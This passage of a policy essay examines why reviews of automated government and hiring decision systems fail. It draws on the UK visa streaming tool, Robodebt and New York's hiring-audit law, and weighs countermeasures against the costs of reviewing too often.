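Robodebt was unlawful from the start, so it isn't an example of a sound rating that later went out of date. But a re-review can fail in the same way if nobody has to act on what it finds.

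### The UK's visa streaming tool

From 2015, the UK Home Office used software to rate visa applications red, amber or green. Staff examined red applications more closely. Nationality was one factor in the rating, and the department kept a secret list of nationalities it considered riskier.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, argued that the tool reinforced its own results because past refusals affected which nationalities were on the list. Suppose 10% of applicants from each of two countries don't qualify for a visa. Staff refuse 10% of applicants from the country rated green but 15% from the one rated red, because they treat red applications with more suspicion. If refusals count towards next year's list, the red country now looks 50% riskier and stays red. Reviewers who compared the colours with the decisions would conclude that the tool worked well.

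In 2017 the independent inspector of borders and immigration warned that the colours could in effect start to determine the outcome of applications. The Home Office used the tool for another three years and stopped because the charity and Foxglove, which campaigns on technology and the law, took it to court. In August 2020, before any hearing, the Home Office agreed to suspend the tool and redesign the process. It did not accept the claimants' allegations, but promised to consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality.

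So no court decided whether the tool was unlawful. The Home Office had an arguable defence, since British law lets ministers authorise some differences in treatment by nationality in immigration decisions. A re-review could have started without a lawsuit and assessed whether the harm was acceptable even if the tool was lawful.

### Signs that a review has failed

These cases suggest six ways in which a review can fail:

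| Failure | Sign | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The owner rates its own system | Outsiders find many more problems in the same files | A reviewer from outside, with access to the data |
| A higher rating brings costs | Many systems score just below a threshold | Someone whose budget doesn't depend on the rating |
| Staff copy the old form | The date is new, but the wording and data are old | A date for each piece of evidence, and a published archive |
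| The review checks accuracy instead of harm | The report gives error rates but doesn't mention complaints | A definition of harm, written before anyone sees the error rates |
| The supplier withholds information | Nobody knows the version number or what has changed | A contract that requires notice of updates and access for testing |
| Nobody can stop the system | The same warning appears in several reports | A named official with authority to suspend it |

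The evidence for these countermeasures is uneven. For outside reviewers, the best evidence is the Comptroller's check in New York, which found at least 17 potential problems where the department had found one. But the hiring audits were also done by independent auditors, whom the employers hired. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used applicant scores generated by a random-number function. They also describe an auditor that marked tools as having "passed" although most applicants' demographic data was missing, and they found no published case of it failing a tool. An outside reviewer therefore needs real data as well as independence, and shouldn't depend on the system's owner for its next contract.

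Costs can discourage honest reviews even when reviews are compulsory. An employer that ignores New York's law risks at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year. Publishing an audit that shows bias could help someone sue for much more. If a lawsuit would cost $10 million and publication made one 10 percentage points more likely, the expected cost of publishing would be $1 million. Wright and colleagues think this gives employers a strong incentive to avoid learning whether their systems are biased. They note that no federal body had offered to protect employers from liability for what they disclosed in such audits. That protection would reduce the financial risk of an honest audit, but it could also leave applicants who had suffered discrimination without compensation.

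Publishing ratings with their dates lets people see when a review has been missed. Gerchick and colleagues could compare the two years only because they had saved copies of the first reports. They recommend that employers keep old audits online and send each audit to the regulator for a central public archive. Publication can also help the people affected. Canada's immigration department released a supplementary document about software that sorts applications for a youth work programme. Immigration lawyers learnt from it that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected the sorting, according to the World Privacy Forum. However, publication doesn't ensure that reviews are carried out. New York's law already required it, and only about half of the 2023 reports were followed by a new one.

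New York's law places its duties on employers, but the companies that sell the tools often hold the data. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in several employers' audits of HireVue tools, possibly because the law allows auditors to pool data from many employers. Readers of those audits could not tell how the tool had treated any one employer's applicants. Hospitals evaluate models more often when they have built them themselves, which suggests that access to a model helps. But those hospitals may also have more technical staff, so this is only weak evidence that better contracts with suppliers would help.

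The evidence for giving an official authority to suspend a system comes from individual cases. Robodebt and the visa tool both continued despite official criticism and stopped under pressure from the courts. This suggests that an official with the power to suspend them could have acted sooner, though one who reported to the minister responsible for the savings might not have used that power. A deadline would strengthen the authority. For example, a system could switch automatically to its fallback if its owner does not respond in writing within 30 days to a credible warning of serious harm. Under this rule, the Department of Social Services could not have left the 2018 legal advice in draft without consequences. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions.

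### The case against frequent review

Frequent reviews can leave staff too little time to do each one well. Suppose a team has 2,000 hours a year for 100 systems, ten of which could do serious harm. If it reviews every system each year, each gets 20 hours. If reading the complaints and interviewing affected people takes 40 hours, none of the reviews will include both, and staff will be tempted to copy the old forms. The team could instead give the ten serious systems 120 hours each and use the remaining 800 hours to review 20 of the others for 40 hours each. If it chose those 20 at random, it would also find some systems whose potential for harm had been rated too low.

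Frequent changes also make rules unstable, which is one reason Bitar and colleagues argued against six-monthly reviews of Canada's directive. The same applies to a single system. If a benefits office changes its threshold in January, June and December, three people with identical circumstances may get different decisions. Caseworkers have to learn each new rule, and the office can't tell what effect one change had before it makes the next.

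The Canadian authors still saw some value in frequent reviews. They credited the first review with clearer requirements and better quality checks, and said the process gave outsiders a regular chance to comment. For a single system, the right frequency also depends on how quickly evidence builds up. A system with few users may have little new evidence to review after six months, but one that makes 100,000 decisions a month may produce enough in a few weeks.

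Robodebt is another reason not to rely on frequent reviews. In 2017 alone, a tribunal member, the Ombudsman and a Senate committee all examined the scheme or its debts. A fourth inquiry that year would probably have changed little, because the people who ran the scheme could ignore it too. An organisation that can ignore its reviews would gain more from giving someone the authority to act on them than from reviewing more often.

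Managers may also argue that reviews are wasteful because they seldom change a rating. A low rate of changes is a good reason to review less often only if the reviews could have found a mistake. An organisation can check this by asking an outside team to repeat ten recent reviews that left the rating unchanged. If the outside team agrees with all ten, that gives some support for a longer interval, but if it would change three, the organisation should improve its reviews before deciding how often to hold them.
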